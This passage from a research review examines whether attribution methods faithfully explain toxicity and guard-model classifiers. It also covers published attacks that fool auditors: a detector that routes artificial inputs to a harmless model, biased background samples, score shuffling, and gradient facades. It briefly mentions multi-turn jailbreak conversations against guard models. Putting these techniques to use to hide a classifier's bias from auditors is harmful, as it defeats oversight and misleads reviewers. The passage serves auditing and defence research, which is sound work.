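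Steerling-8B attributes an output to the input using Integrated Gradients with the mask as the baseline. The calculation passes through blends of the mask's embedding and the word's embedding. Masked training supplies only whole masks and whole words, although Madsen and colleagues describe the blends as states the model was trained on. A Shapley calculation would fit the training better because it uses no blends.

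Madsen and colleagues track interpretability measures as their models grow, but these measures are about internal concepts, so they don't show that the input attributions are more faithful. The loss in ability seems moderate. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

### What is neutral for a policy violation?

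Even a model that handles masks perfectly needs a sensible starting score. In sentiment analysis, zero can be a natural midpoint between positive and negative, but policy violations have no such midpoint. A probability of zero means that the post is certainly harmless, while log-odds of zero mean a 50% chance of a violation.

Arguably, a classifier should give a text with no information the average rate of violations, but that average depends on which texts are counted. Only 0.29% of the tweets in the one-day sample described earlier were hateful, whereas developers often train classifiers on sets with far more unsafe texts. A fully masked post could reasonably score close to either rate.

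A reviewer may learn more from a comparison with an acceptable post than from one with a row of masks. Suppose "I hate women" scores 0.92, "I hate Mondays" scores 0.04 and "I respect women" scores 0.03. The comparison with "I hate Mondays" attributes the whole difference of 0.88 to "women", and the comparison with "I respect women" attributes the whole difference of 0.89 to "hate". Neither rewrite is the only correct baseline, but together they show that the classifier reacts to hostility towards a group, which is roughly what a hate speech policy forbids. Both are also ordinary sentences, so they resemble the classifier's training data.

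Software can write such comparisons. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's experiment, an attribution method picked the most important tokens, and a second language model rewrote them to change the classifier's answer. This second model started with 10% of the tokens and rewrote more until the answer changed or the share reached 50%. On film reviews with the fine-tuned Gemma, the average share rewritten was 32% to 35% when tokens were chosen by gradient size. It was 44% to 46% with KernelSHAP, about the same as with random tokens. Sampling error may explain some of KernelSHAP's poor result, but its top words were little help in finding a small edit that changed the decision.

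A rewrite can clear the flag and still be harmful. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that the rewriting model may exploit shortcuts in the classifier. In moderation, it might misspell a slur and leave the abuse intact, so someone still has to compare the new text with the policy. But some shortcuts are useful to see, such as when changing only the name of a group clears the flag.

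## Tests of faithfulness on toxicity and other text classifiers

The most common test of faithfulness removes the highlighted words and checks how far the score falls, so its result also depends on the filler that replaces them. In other tests, researchers plant a known shortcut in the training data to see whether an attribution highlights it, or change the model's internal state and measure the effect. Many papers compare highlights with words that people marked, but this only measures plausibility.

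### Deleting the highlighted words

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of language models, popularized two deletion scores. If *x* is the text, *r* the highlighted words and *f* the classifier's score, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the highlighted words are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only the highlighted words are kept, so a low value is good. The table applies both measures to the invented scores for the three posts discussed earlier, with one word highlighted in each post.

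| Post | Highlighted word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate women" | "hate" | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| "I hate women" | "women" | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| "Idiot! Moron!" | "idiot" | 0 | 0 |
| "Drop dead" | "dead" | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In "I hate women", highlighting "hate" scores better on both measures, which fits the word's higher Shapley value. In "Idiot! Moron!", neither word can have a comprehensiveness above zero. The way a classifier combines words can therefore cause a bad deletion score, so a fair comparison of attribution methods has to use the same classifier and texts.

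Scores from different papers are often not comparable either. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides the fall in score by the original score, which turns the 0.72 for "hate" into 0.78. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reverses the sign of sufficiency so that high values are good. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) removes features, starting with the highest-ranked, until none are left, and averages the falls in score. For "I hate women", the average is 0.91 if "hate" is ranked first and 0.88 if "women" is. The gap is small because every ranking ends with the same empty text.

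Sarpong and Commey also list a test of whether the attributions add up to the difference between the text's score and the baseline's. SHAP and Integrated Gradients pass by construction, so passing doesn't show that they credit the right words. A display that assigned the entire 0.90 difference to "I" would also pass.

### Why deletion tests favour some methods

Suppose an attribution method replaces each word in turn with a mask token and ranks the words by how much this lowers the classifier's score. If the faithfulness test also replaces words with mask tokens, no other method can do better on the first word removed. This guarantee does not hold if the test uses a different filler.

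*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) found this bias in published results. An earlier paper had reported that attributions were more accurate when BERT suggested replacements for the removed word, but its test also used BERT's replacements. Pham and colleagues compared that method with deleting each word, and ran the test once with BERT's replacements and once with deletion. They removed up to 20% of the words, starting with those given the highest attribution, and measured the average remaining confidence, so lower numbers are better.

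| Texts and attribution method | Test deletes words | Test uses BERT's replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, deletion | **0.424** | 0.507 |
| Film reviews, BERT's replacements | 0.473 | **0.492** |
| Sentence pairs, deletion | **0.251** | 0.333 |
| Sentence pairs, BERT's replacements | 0.391 | **0.282** |

On both datasets, each method scores best on the test that removes words the same way the method does. Pham and colleagues argue that comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same bias in principle.

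Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that the problem exists even for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Setting an input to zero changes the output by the weight times the input, so methods that rank inputs by this product, including Integrated Gradients, are optimal. Adding random noise changes the output in proportion to the weight alone, so methods that rank inputs by the gradient are optimal. In tests of more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, the ranking of the methods also changed a great deal with the filler.

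A possible remedy is to remove the top-ranked words from the training data as well, so that the classifier is retrained on texts with gaps, and then measure how much accuracy falls. A larger fall suggests that the ranking found more important words. When Pham and colleagues tried this with film reviews, accuracy fell to 74.6% after they removed the top 10% of words ranked by deletion, and to 76.2% when they used BERT's replacements to rank the words. Deletion therefore did slightly better here, and the differences in their other retraining tests were not statistically significant. But retraining creates a different model from the one that flagged the post, and the new model can learn to rely on the remaining words.

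Pham and colleagues also randomized the weights of a classifier's final layer, which should change a faithful attribution. When BERT chose the replacement words, some words kept an attribution near zero whatever the weights were. In a sentence about "hot air balloons", BERT gave "hot" a probability of almost 1 as the hidden word, so the same word was put back and the classifier's score hardly changed. The same could happen with "Klux" in "Ku Klux Klan".

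Developers can also game deletion scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) showed that training can greatly inflate a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions on ordinary texts. This works because the model can learn to treat texts with missing words differently. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a version of the deletion test that blanks out only part of each word's embedding, in proportion to the word's attribution. The altered texts are less strange, but still unlike anything a user would write.

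### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can also train a model so that they know in advance which words matter, rather than inferring this from deletions. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added artificial tokens such as "#0" and "#1" to some training texts and set the labels to match. In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In a harder version, the token determined the label only if a second added token was also present, and in another, the label depended on the order of two tokens.

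They checked that the model had learned the rule by testing it on new texts whose labels followed the rule. It was almost always right, while a model trained on the original data scored 50%, no better than chance. A faithful attribution should therefore rank the planted tokens at the top.

One of the datasets consisted of Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for a BERT classifier on this dataset. LIME, which predates KernelSHAP, also fits a regression to the scores of randomly masked texts. Gradient size measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in a word's embedding.

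| Method | One token | Two tokens together | Two tokens in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask baseline, log-odds | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding baseline, log-odds | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask baseline, probability | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

LIME always found a single planted token but often missed one of a pair. Integrated Gradients did poorly throughout, and switching from log-odds to probabilities cut its success with a single token from 0.69 to 0.28. The ranking reversed for an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. Integrated Gradients, computed on log-odds with a baseline of zeros, found 95% to 100% of the tokens planted in the toxicity data, while gradient size found only 37% to 56%. A platform therefore can't assume that the best method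 for one classifier will be best for another.

Gradient size doesn't show reviewers whether a word raised or lowered the score. Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP, and each result comes from a single trained model. Their shortcuts also determined the label completely, which real words rarely do.

Still, some guard models react to particular words. *Safety Reconstructed* tested guard models on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt-injection attacks, which try to override an AI system's instructions. The Granite guard model wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of prompts with three. LLaDA-Guard and Google's ShieldGemma flagged none. Because some models make more errors when a prompt contains more trigger words, methods that can find only single-word shortcuts are not enough.

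### Necessity and sufficiency in hate speech classifiers

A Shapley value mixes a word's effect in nearly empty texts with its effect in nearly complete ones. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, replaced the single number with two. Necessity is the chance that replacing the word clears the flag. Sufficiency is the chance that putting the word into a similar, unflagged text produces a flag:

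$$N_i=P\bigl(f(c_{i\leftarrow a'})=1-y\mid c_i=a,\ f(c)=y\bigr)$$

$$S_i=P\bigl(f(c_{i\leftarrow a})=y\mid c_i=a',\ f(c)=1-y\bigr)$$

Here *f* is the classifier's decision, *y* = 1 stands for a flag, *c* is a text similar to the flagged one, *a* is the word at position *i*, and *a*′ is a replacement. In "I hate women", a good hate speech classifier should give "women" low sufficiency, since mentioning women is not hateful, but fairly high necessity, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech.

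The necessity and sufficiency scores distinguish cases that SHAP highlights in the same way. Either word of "Idiot! Moron!" is sufficient for the flag, so neither is necessary, whereas "Drop dead" is flagged only when both words are present.

To estimate the scores, Balkır and colleagues hide random sets of words and have a language model fill the gaps. They always hide "women" when estimating its necessity and never hide it when estimating its sufficiency. They aim for about 100 variants per word. The language model learned to fill gaps from harmless posts only, because otherwise the word "women" might lead it to write a new insult, and the classifier would flag the text for that insult. The method needs only the classifier's yes-or-no decisions, so a website could use it with a commercial moderation service.

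They tested it with HateCheck, a collection of short sentences built from handwritten templates to find faults in hate speech classifiers. They trained BERT twice on each of three datasets, once with labels for hate speech and once with labels for abuse in general. For each of the six classifiers, they measured the scores of "women" and "Muslims" in openly hateful sentences. They then counted how often each one wrongly flagged neutral or positive sentences, such as "Muslims are great".

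| Classifier | "Muslims": sufficiency | "Muslims": SHAP | "Muslims": wrong flags | "Women": sufficiency | "Women": SHAP | "Women": wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.81 | 0.84 | 78% | 0.29 | 0.36 | 2% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.82 | 0.39 | 78% | 0.34 | −0.07 | 2% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.74 | 0.89 | 78% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 2% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.41 | 0.37 | 22% | 0.43 | 0.42 | 31% |
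| Vidgen, hate | 0.88 | 0.95 | 82% | 0.71 | 0.89 | 36% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.88 | 0.75 | 96% | 0.64 | 0.66 | 42% |

Five of the six classifiers flagged at least 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims, and the word "Muslims" had high sufficiency in all five. SHAP values were a less reliable warning of these false flags. "Muslims" had nearly the same SHAP value in the two abuse classifiers trained on the Founta and Davidson data (0.39 and 0.37), but its sufficiency was 0.82 in one and 0.41 in the other. The first wrongly flagged 78% of the harmless sentences, and the second flagged 22%.

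SHAP was still informative. Across the twelve combinations of classifier and group, its correlation with wrong flags was 0.76, compared with 0.95 for sufficiency. Sufficiency also did not reflect every difference between groups. It was similar for "Muslims" in the Davidson hate classifier (0.74) and "women" in the Vidgen hate classifier (0.71), but the rates of wrong flags were 78% and 36%.

SHAP values describe the score of one hateful sentence and aren't meant to predict errors on harmless ones. But a reviewer who sees "Muslims" highlighted in red would want to know whether the classifier flags almost any mention of Muslims.

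Low necessity for group names pointed to a different fault, flagging hostility toward objects. The necessity of "women" (0.54) and "Muslims" (0.65) was lowest for the Founta abuse classifier, which also flagged 37% of hostile sentences about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". Their necessity was highest for the Vidgen hate classifier, at 0.96 and 0.97, and it flagged none of these sentences.

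These results all come from short template sentences about two groups. Longer posts have more gaps to fill, and Balkır and colleagues report that the replacements tended to get worse as the number of gaps rose.

### SHAP and Integrated Gradients on news comments

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) used longer, real texts from Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from about 50 news websites. They trained RoBERTa on 20,000 comments and tested it on 4,000. Its accuracy was 0.94, but a classifier that flagged nothing would have reached 0.92. Its F1 score on the toxic class, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of toxic comments found, was only 0.62. Of its 314 flags, 118 (38%) were wrong, and it missed 120 toxic comments.

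Dhara and Sheth found that SHAP put most of the weight on a few explicit words, such as insults, while Integrated Gradients spread it more widely. In false positives, SHAP sometimes highlighted a swear word or political term that wasn't toxic in context. They concluded that Integrated Gradients reflects context more but is harder to read.

The researchers read selected examples qualitatively instead of running automated faithfulness tests, so their comparison can't establish which method describes the classifier better. In one harmless comment, the three tokens with the highest Integrated Gradients attributions were "away", "war" and "to". Those attributions might reflect the context of the whole comment or might be noise. Deleting those words and rescoring the comment would have been a simple check.

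### Agreement with words that people marked

*HateXplain* (2020) was the first hate speech benchmark in which annotators marked the words that supported their labels (human rationales). It has about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, and three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. HateBRXplain provides rationales for 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments, and *X-MuTeST* (2026) provides them in Hindi, Telugu and English.

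Matching these marks doesn't make an attribution faithful. If a classifier relies on something irrelevant, a faithful attribution should disagree with the annotators.

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* found that human rationales don't necessarily score well on deletion tests of sufficiency or comprehensiveness either. A benchmark that rewards both agreement with people and good deletion scores can therefore have conflicting criteria.

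These datasets are least helpful for wrong flags. As *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) notes, normal posts in HateXplain have no rationales, so when a classifier wrongly flags one, there is no human rationale to compare the highlights with. Some labels are also doubtful. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 posts on which a classifier disagreed with the HateXplain label and judged 335 of them problematic.

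Annotators also disagree about which words matter. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) report agreement of 0.49 on the marked words in HateXplain and 0.62 in HateBRXplain, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They compared two ways of training BERT models with human rationales. Supervised rational attention (SRA) trains the model on labels and rationales together. Masked rationale prediction (MRP) trains it first to fill in hidden parts of the rationales, then to predict labels. The explanations are the models' attention weights, which govern how much each word contributes as the model processes the text.

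The table shows the versions trained on majority labels and rationales. The soft scores blank out part of each word's embedding instead of removing whole words.

| Score, and which direction is better | English: MRP | English: SRA | Portuguese: MRP | Portuguese: SRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with human rationales, higher | 0.14 | **0.54** | 0.45 | **0.72** |
| Comprehensiveness, higher | **0.48** | 0.42 | 0.16 | **0.45** |
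| Sufficiency, lower | 0.07 | **−0.01** | 0.05 | **−0.04** |
| Soft comprehensiveness, higher | **0.65** | 0.44 | 0.12 | **0.43** |
| Soft sufficiency, lower | **0.15** | 0.28 | 0.28 | **0.11** |

On the English posts, SRA's highlights matched the annotators' far more closely, but MRP did better on three of the four faithfulness scores. On the Portuguese comments, SRA did better on every measure. Someone who tested only one dataset or metric could therefore recommend either method. The two methods also produce different classifiers, which weakens the comparison. A higher deletion score may reflect a classifier whose score falls more easily rather than a better explanation. Muscato and colleagues leave tests of SHAP and Integrated Gradients to future work.

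*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark covering 18 guard models, uses a similar overlap score called attribution accuracy. It compares the evidence a guard model gives with reference evidence by counting shared tokens. A guard model could score well by quoting the most suspicious passage, even if it reached its verdict in some other way.

### Intervening inside the model

Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions. One requirement is that the attribution predicts, within a stated tolerance, how those interventions change the output. The interventions can change the input, for example by masking a word, or change variables inside the model. An attribution might pass tests that use one kind of intervention and fail tests that use the other.

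Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested attributions to a model's internal features rather than to words. They broke the internal activity of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, into thousands of features using a sparse autoencoder, a second network in which only some features are active at a time. They trained a small classifier on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method to attribute its output to the features.

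For comparison, they strengthened one feature at a time and measured how much this changed GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The three attribution methods agreed with one another fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80 across 116 features. But for both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the size of the attributions correlated at only about 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. None of the three methods predicted the direction of the effects.

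Xie and Al-Moubayed also made edits with a known effect, either adding a clause that expressed a sentiment or deleting the one word that did. They used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to measure how well attributions picked out the features whose activity had changed. SHAP scored 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions, even though GPT-2's word preference moved in the right direction for 77% of the deletions. The researchers suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect.

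These results don't transfer directly to highlighted words, because they come from one small model and a sentiment task. The attributions also explained the small classifier, while the interventions measured GPT-2 itself, so an attribution could describe the classifier correctly and still match the interventions poorly. But the experiment is a good reason not to treat agreement between methods as proof that they are right. If SHAP and Integrated Gradients both highlight "idiots", they could be making the same mistake.

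### Guard models and whole conversations

The most direct recent test on guard models used conversations in which a user leads a chatbot step by step towards a harmful answer. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, trained a separate model, MTAG-Probe, to find which of the user's words led to the unsafe outcome. To create its training data, they replaced messages or phrases with neutral text, replayed the conversation and measured how much safer the result became.

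They then applied it to another dataset's attack conversations, using those that Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma had judged unsafe. They deleted 15% of the user's words and counted how often the verdict changed to safe.

| Words deleted | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|
| MTAG-Probe's top-ranked words | 50.6% | 28.7% |
| Random words | 17.7% | 15.2% |
| Words from a list of suspicious vocabulary | 7.2% | 7.0% |

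Deleting random words cleared more than one in six of Llama Guard's flags, so a deletion test without a random comparison would make any attribution look better than it is. Deleting the suspicious words cleared even fewer flags than deleting random ones. In these conversations, a display that highlighted only suspicious words would have missed most of what Llama Guard's verdicts depended on.

MTAG-Probe works without access to Llama Guard, so it is not an attribution of that model's score. Its success shows that the guard's verdict often depends on the deleted words, but not how the guard uses them. On a smaller set of conversations, MTAG-Probe was also better than Integrated Gradients at ranking the messages that contained evidence, with an average precision of 91.5% against 76.0%, though it had the advantage of training on labels of this kind.

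In a comparison with language models as explainers, MTAG-Probe also highlighted supposed evidence in 28.7% of conversations that had no annotated evidence. The chatbot that had written the replies did so in 99.3% when asked to identify the evidence. On harmless conversations about sensitive subjects, MTAG-Probe's rate was 42.2%. If a conversation is wrongly flagged, a reviewer could therefore see convincing highlights on innocent messages.

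A classifier can detect unsafe conversations well without reliably highlighting the words its decisions depend on. A version of MTAG-Probe that did not connect information across messages was slightly better at detection than the full version, but deleting its top-ranked words changed its classification in only 17.0% of cases, compared with 48.4% for the full version. Most of the full version's advantage came from selecting the right messages. When Subramanian and colleagues deleted random words from those same messages, the classification still changed in 44.0% of cases.

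## Attack experiments that change the explanation and keep the decision

In all the tests so far, nobody was trying to make the attributions wrong. But a platform might try to, in order to hide from an auditor that its classifier reacts to the word "muslim". Someone who writes an abusive post might also choose words that move the highlights onto harmless parts of the text, so that the flag looks like a mistake and a reviewer overturns it.

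Researchers have tried both in the laboratory. The platform has the easier job because it controls the classifier, the explainer and often the data an auditor sees, while the writer controls only the text.

### A separate model for artificial inputs

SHAP and LIME send the classifier inputs with parts missing or replaced, and these seldom look like anything a real user would send. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, turned this into an attack. They train a detector to tell real inputs from artificial ones. If *f* is a biased classifier and *ψ* a harmless one, the operator deploys

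$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x)&\text{if the detector takes }x\text{ for a real input}\\ \psi(x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Real people get the biased decision, while SHAP and LIME mostly measure *ψ*.

Suppose a safety classifier gives 0.9 to every post that mentions Muslims and 0 to every other post. Its operator adds a rule that any text containing a mask token scores 0.9 if it contains a swear word and 0 otherwise. The classifier flags the harmless post "Damn good Muslim bakery" because it contains the word "Muslim". But in the Shapley calculation, every text except the complete post contains a mask, so the score rises by 0.9 exactly when "damn" is added. The calculation therefore attributes the whole 0.9 to "damn" and none of it to "Muslim".

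The trick works less well on "Good Muslim bakery". No masked version contains a swear word, so all of them score 0, while the complete post scores 0.9. The attributions have to add up to 0.9, so each of the three words gets 0.3. Slack and colleagues give the same reason for finding SHAP harder to fool than LIME. When no single feature stands out, the requirement to add up spreads the credit over several features, including the sensitive one.

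Their experiments used three tabular datasets. COMPAS covers 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, Communities and Crime covers 1,994 American communities, and German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. The biased classifiers were as biased as possible. On COMPAS, for instance, the classifier rated every African-American defendant as high-risk and everyone else as low-risk. The harmless classifiers used one or two decoy features unrelated to race, except on German Credit, where the harmless classifier used the loan rate as a percentage of income. The table shows how often the attack kept the sensitive feature out of first place in the ranking.

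| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | – |

The attack on LIME left every decision unchanged, but hiding the bias from SHAP changed up to a quarter of the decisions the operator wanted to make. In the SHAP attack, the program matched the biased classifier's decisions on 91% of COMPAS cases, 80% of German Credit cases and 75% of Communities and Crime cases, presumably because the detector misclassified some real cases as artificial.

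There seems to be no published test of this attack on a text classifier. Detection would probably be easier with text, because people hardly ever type a mask token into a comment, whereas an invented defendant can look much like a real one. The detector also doesn't have to be perfect. On COMPAS, the attack on LIME worked well once the detector's F1 score passed 0.8, and SHAP's rankings began to shift at about 0.45, although hiding race completely from SHAP required a very accurate detector.

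#### Defences and their cost

An auditor can make the artificial inputs harder to spot by having a language model fill the gaps. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's experiment, texts completed this way were much closer to an instruction-following model's normal inputs than masked texts were. This method requires a second model and more computing time, and the attributions partly reflect what the second model tends to write. An operator who knows which language model the auditor uses could also train a detector on its output.

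A simpler check is to skip the explainer and replace "Muslim" with "Christian" in real sentences. Both versions look like ordinary posts, so both go to the biased classifier and the auditor can see the difference in score. Hartmann and colleagues tested commercial moderation services this way, using only the scores. But the auditor has to guess which words to swap, and the attribution was meant to identify those words.

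Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, object to the attack's whole set-up. They argue that a deep network is a black box because its calculations are too complicated to follow, not because people are barred from seeing them. They see no compelling reason to run attribution methods on a sealed program, and say the attack fails once people know the model's structure. This is convincing for a program with a separate detector in it, which an engineer reading the code would notice. But inspecting the code requires the platform to give up some secrecy and the auditor to have time and skill, and a website that buys scores from a commercial service can't see the code at all.

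Researchers are still proposing new explainers as a defence. *SHLIME* (2025) responds to this attack and uses Slack and colleagues' COMPAS results as its reference. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) tests its explainer on the same three datasets, again with classifiers that consist of a single if-statement about race or gender. Success on such simple classifiers would not show that the explainer works on a neural network that reads posts.

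### Choosing the comparison data

An operator can also change the explanation without changing the classifier, by choosing the data used to compute it. Many SHAP calculations fill in absent features from a background sample of other cases. If the dataset has more than 100 cases, parts of the SHAP software draw 100 of them at random. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, showed that a company can manipulate the explanation if it draws the sample itself.

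In the paper's scenario, an auditor has found that a model gives men better scores than women. The company replies that the model doesn't use gender directly, and that other, acceptable features explain the gap. To check this, the auditor wants to compare women with men using SHAP and average the attributions. For privacy reasons, the company sends a sample of each group rather than its full dataset.

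The company samples the women at random. For the men, it first works out how much gender would matter in comparisons with each man, then favours those for whom it matters least. In an invented example, comparisons with half the men give gender an attribution of −0.10, and comparisons with the other half give −0.02. A random sample of men averages −0.06. If three quarters of the sample comes from the second group, the average is −0.04.

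The auditor has the model's scores for everyone and can test whether the scores in the sample look like a random draw. The company therefore balances a small attribution for gender against a distribution of scores close to the true one.

Laberge and colleagues carried out 46 such attacks on neural networks and tree-based models, with samples of 200. The median attack cut the sensitive feature's attribution by about 90% on COMPAS and a Portuguese bank's customer data, and by about 50% on census income data and Communities and Crime. In one census example, gender's attribution went from the most negative to the sixth most negative. The auditor's statistical tests consistently failed to detect the manipulation.

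Those tests covered only scores. A sample can match the population in its scores but have unusual inputs, and checking the inputs would require the records that the company refused to share. As a defence, the auditor could draw the sample, or both sides could agree on it before anyone computes an attribution, though either option would take some privacy or control from the company.

The attack would matter less for highlighted words. If a display uses a mask token as its baseline, there is no sample to bias. The attack could work where a platform compares flagged posts with a collection of ordinary ones. But the published version lowers an average attribution over many cases, and Laberge and colleagues did not try to change the explanation of a particular case.

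An operator can also manipulate an explanation by changing how the data is encoded. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes an operator who sorts a continuous feature into brackets, chosen to push a protected feature as far down the SHAP ranking as possible while keeping a set level of fidelity. For text, the equivalent would be choosing between tokens, words and phrases. In the earlier example, splitting "women" into two fragments changed the top word of "I hate women". An auditor can prevent this manipulation with little effort by choosing the units instead of the operator.

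### Reordering the scores

In *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks*, Yuan and Dasgupta (2024) exploit Shapley values' reliance on averages. Their program scores a batch of people without using gender, then reassigns those scores so that men get the higher ones. In a moderation version, a queue might hold four posts with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, where the two lowest-scoring posts mention Muslims. After the shuffle, those two would have 0.9 and 0.7, but the average would still be 0.55. Yuan and Dasgupta prove that exact Shapley values give the protected feature zero, because the value function averages over many such scores.

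The proof also suggests that an auditor could catch the operator by rescoring posts one at a time, which takes one call per post. A post scored alone has nothing to swap with, so it keeps its original score. The Shapley values explain that score and add up to its difference from the average, but the auditor would find that the post has a different score in the queue. Yuan and Dasgupta acknowledge that consistency checks could expose the attack, and that an operator who receives posts in single calls would have to keep a record of earlier calls.

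The SHAP software only approximates Shapley values, which surprisingly helps an auditor detect the shuffling. On German Credit, when the program shuffled the whole ranking by gender, SHAP ranked gender as the top feature for 67.1% of applicants. When it shuffled only the top 15% of scores, gender ranked first for 1.7% of applicants and second or third for another 39.5%. An auditor who read only the top feature would usually miss the smaller shuffle, but one who read the top three might notice it.

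*The Unseen Hand* (2026) develops stealthier shuffles, which limit how far any item can move and repeat the process many times, making each move with low probability. Its tests include medical data from Bangladesh. Like Yuan and Dasgupta's experiments on admissions, diabetes and credit, they provide little evidence about text. A shuffle can do little against a safety classifier that compares each post with a fixed threshold. A platform that sends reviewers the highest-scoring posts first would be more vulnerable, because a small reordering can change which posts they read.

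### Misleading gradients in a text model

Of the attacks by an operator, the one in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) is the most relevant to moderation, because it was designed for language models. Wang and colleagues add a second network, which they call a facade, to the original one:

$$\tilde f(y\mid x)=f_{\text{orig}}(y\mid x)+g(y\mid x)$$

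They train the facade *g* to give every label *y* about the same output, so it hardly affects the predicted label. They also train it to have very steep gradients at words of their choice, either the first word of the text or common words like "the" and "of". The facade therefore determines the gradients while the original network still determines the predictions.

The experiments used BERT on film reviews, pairs of sentences, questions about a passage, and short biographies of surgeons and physicians. On the reviews, adding a facade aimed at the first word changed accuracy from 92.7% to 92.8% and left 99% of the predictions the same. The table shows how often the first word received the highest attribution.

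| Task | Gradient, original | Gradient, with facade | Integrated Gradients, original | Integrated Gradients, with facade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8.3% | 99.5% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Sentence pairs | 0.6% | 98.3% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Questions | 0.5% | 49.0% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Biographies | 5.8% | 97.4% | 1.0% | 2.9% |

The Integrated Gradients attributions barely changed. Wang and colleagues explain this with one of the method's axioms, which says that two models with the same output for every input must get the same attributions. A surface can be steep at many points without rising much overall, like a rippled pond, and Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes along a whole path, so most of the ripples cancel. But when Wang and colleagues also retrained the original network to have small gradients of its own, Integrated Gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of film reviews,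 and accuracy fell by 0.3 points.

The experiment on biographies shows that an operator might hide a classifier's reliance on gender. Wang and colleagues removed most female surgeons and male physicians from the data so that the classifier would learn to rely on gender. The gradient attribution of words like "he" and "her" was 15% above that of the average token in the original network, and 56% below it with a facade aimed at common words. They had trained that facade on film reviews and reused it, so hiding the bias took little extra work. With the facade in place, Integrated Gradients still gave the pronouns about 50% more attribution than the average token.

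In the experiments with planted shortcuts, gradient size was by far the best way to find the words that a BERT toxicity classifier relied on, and Integrated Gradients was poor. This is awkward for an auditor, because a dishonest operator can very easily defeat a method closely related to the one that works best on an honest classifier.

Wang and colleagues recommend using several analysis methods that differ as much as possible. SHAP and LIME use only the model's outputs, so misleading gradients don't affect them. Slack and colleagues likewise found that a program built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, although some programs built to fool SHAP also fooled LIME. Wang and colleagues were unsure whether one model could fool every method at once. Running three methods takes more computing time, and when they disagree, the auditor still has to find out which is wrong.

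Direct access to the model helps less against this attack than against one that uses a separate detector. Ju and colleagues say that knowing the structure defeats this attack too, but Wang and colleagues point out that an operator can blend the two networks so that the weights alone don't reveal the facade. Retraining the network might remove the facade, but if the explanation then changes, nobody can tell whether the facade is gone or the model now works differently.

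### Rewording the post

Research on images had already shown that tiny changes to an input can transform its gradient explanation. Sarpong and Commey summarize the geometry behind this for a common type of network, whose score is made up of flat pieces joined at edges. The gradient is constant within a piece and jumps at an edge, even though the score hardly changes there. An attacker can reach such an edge in an image by altering pixels too slightly for anyone to see. The writer of a post has to change whole words, and readers can see those changes.

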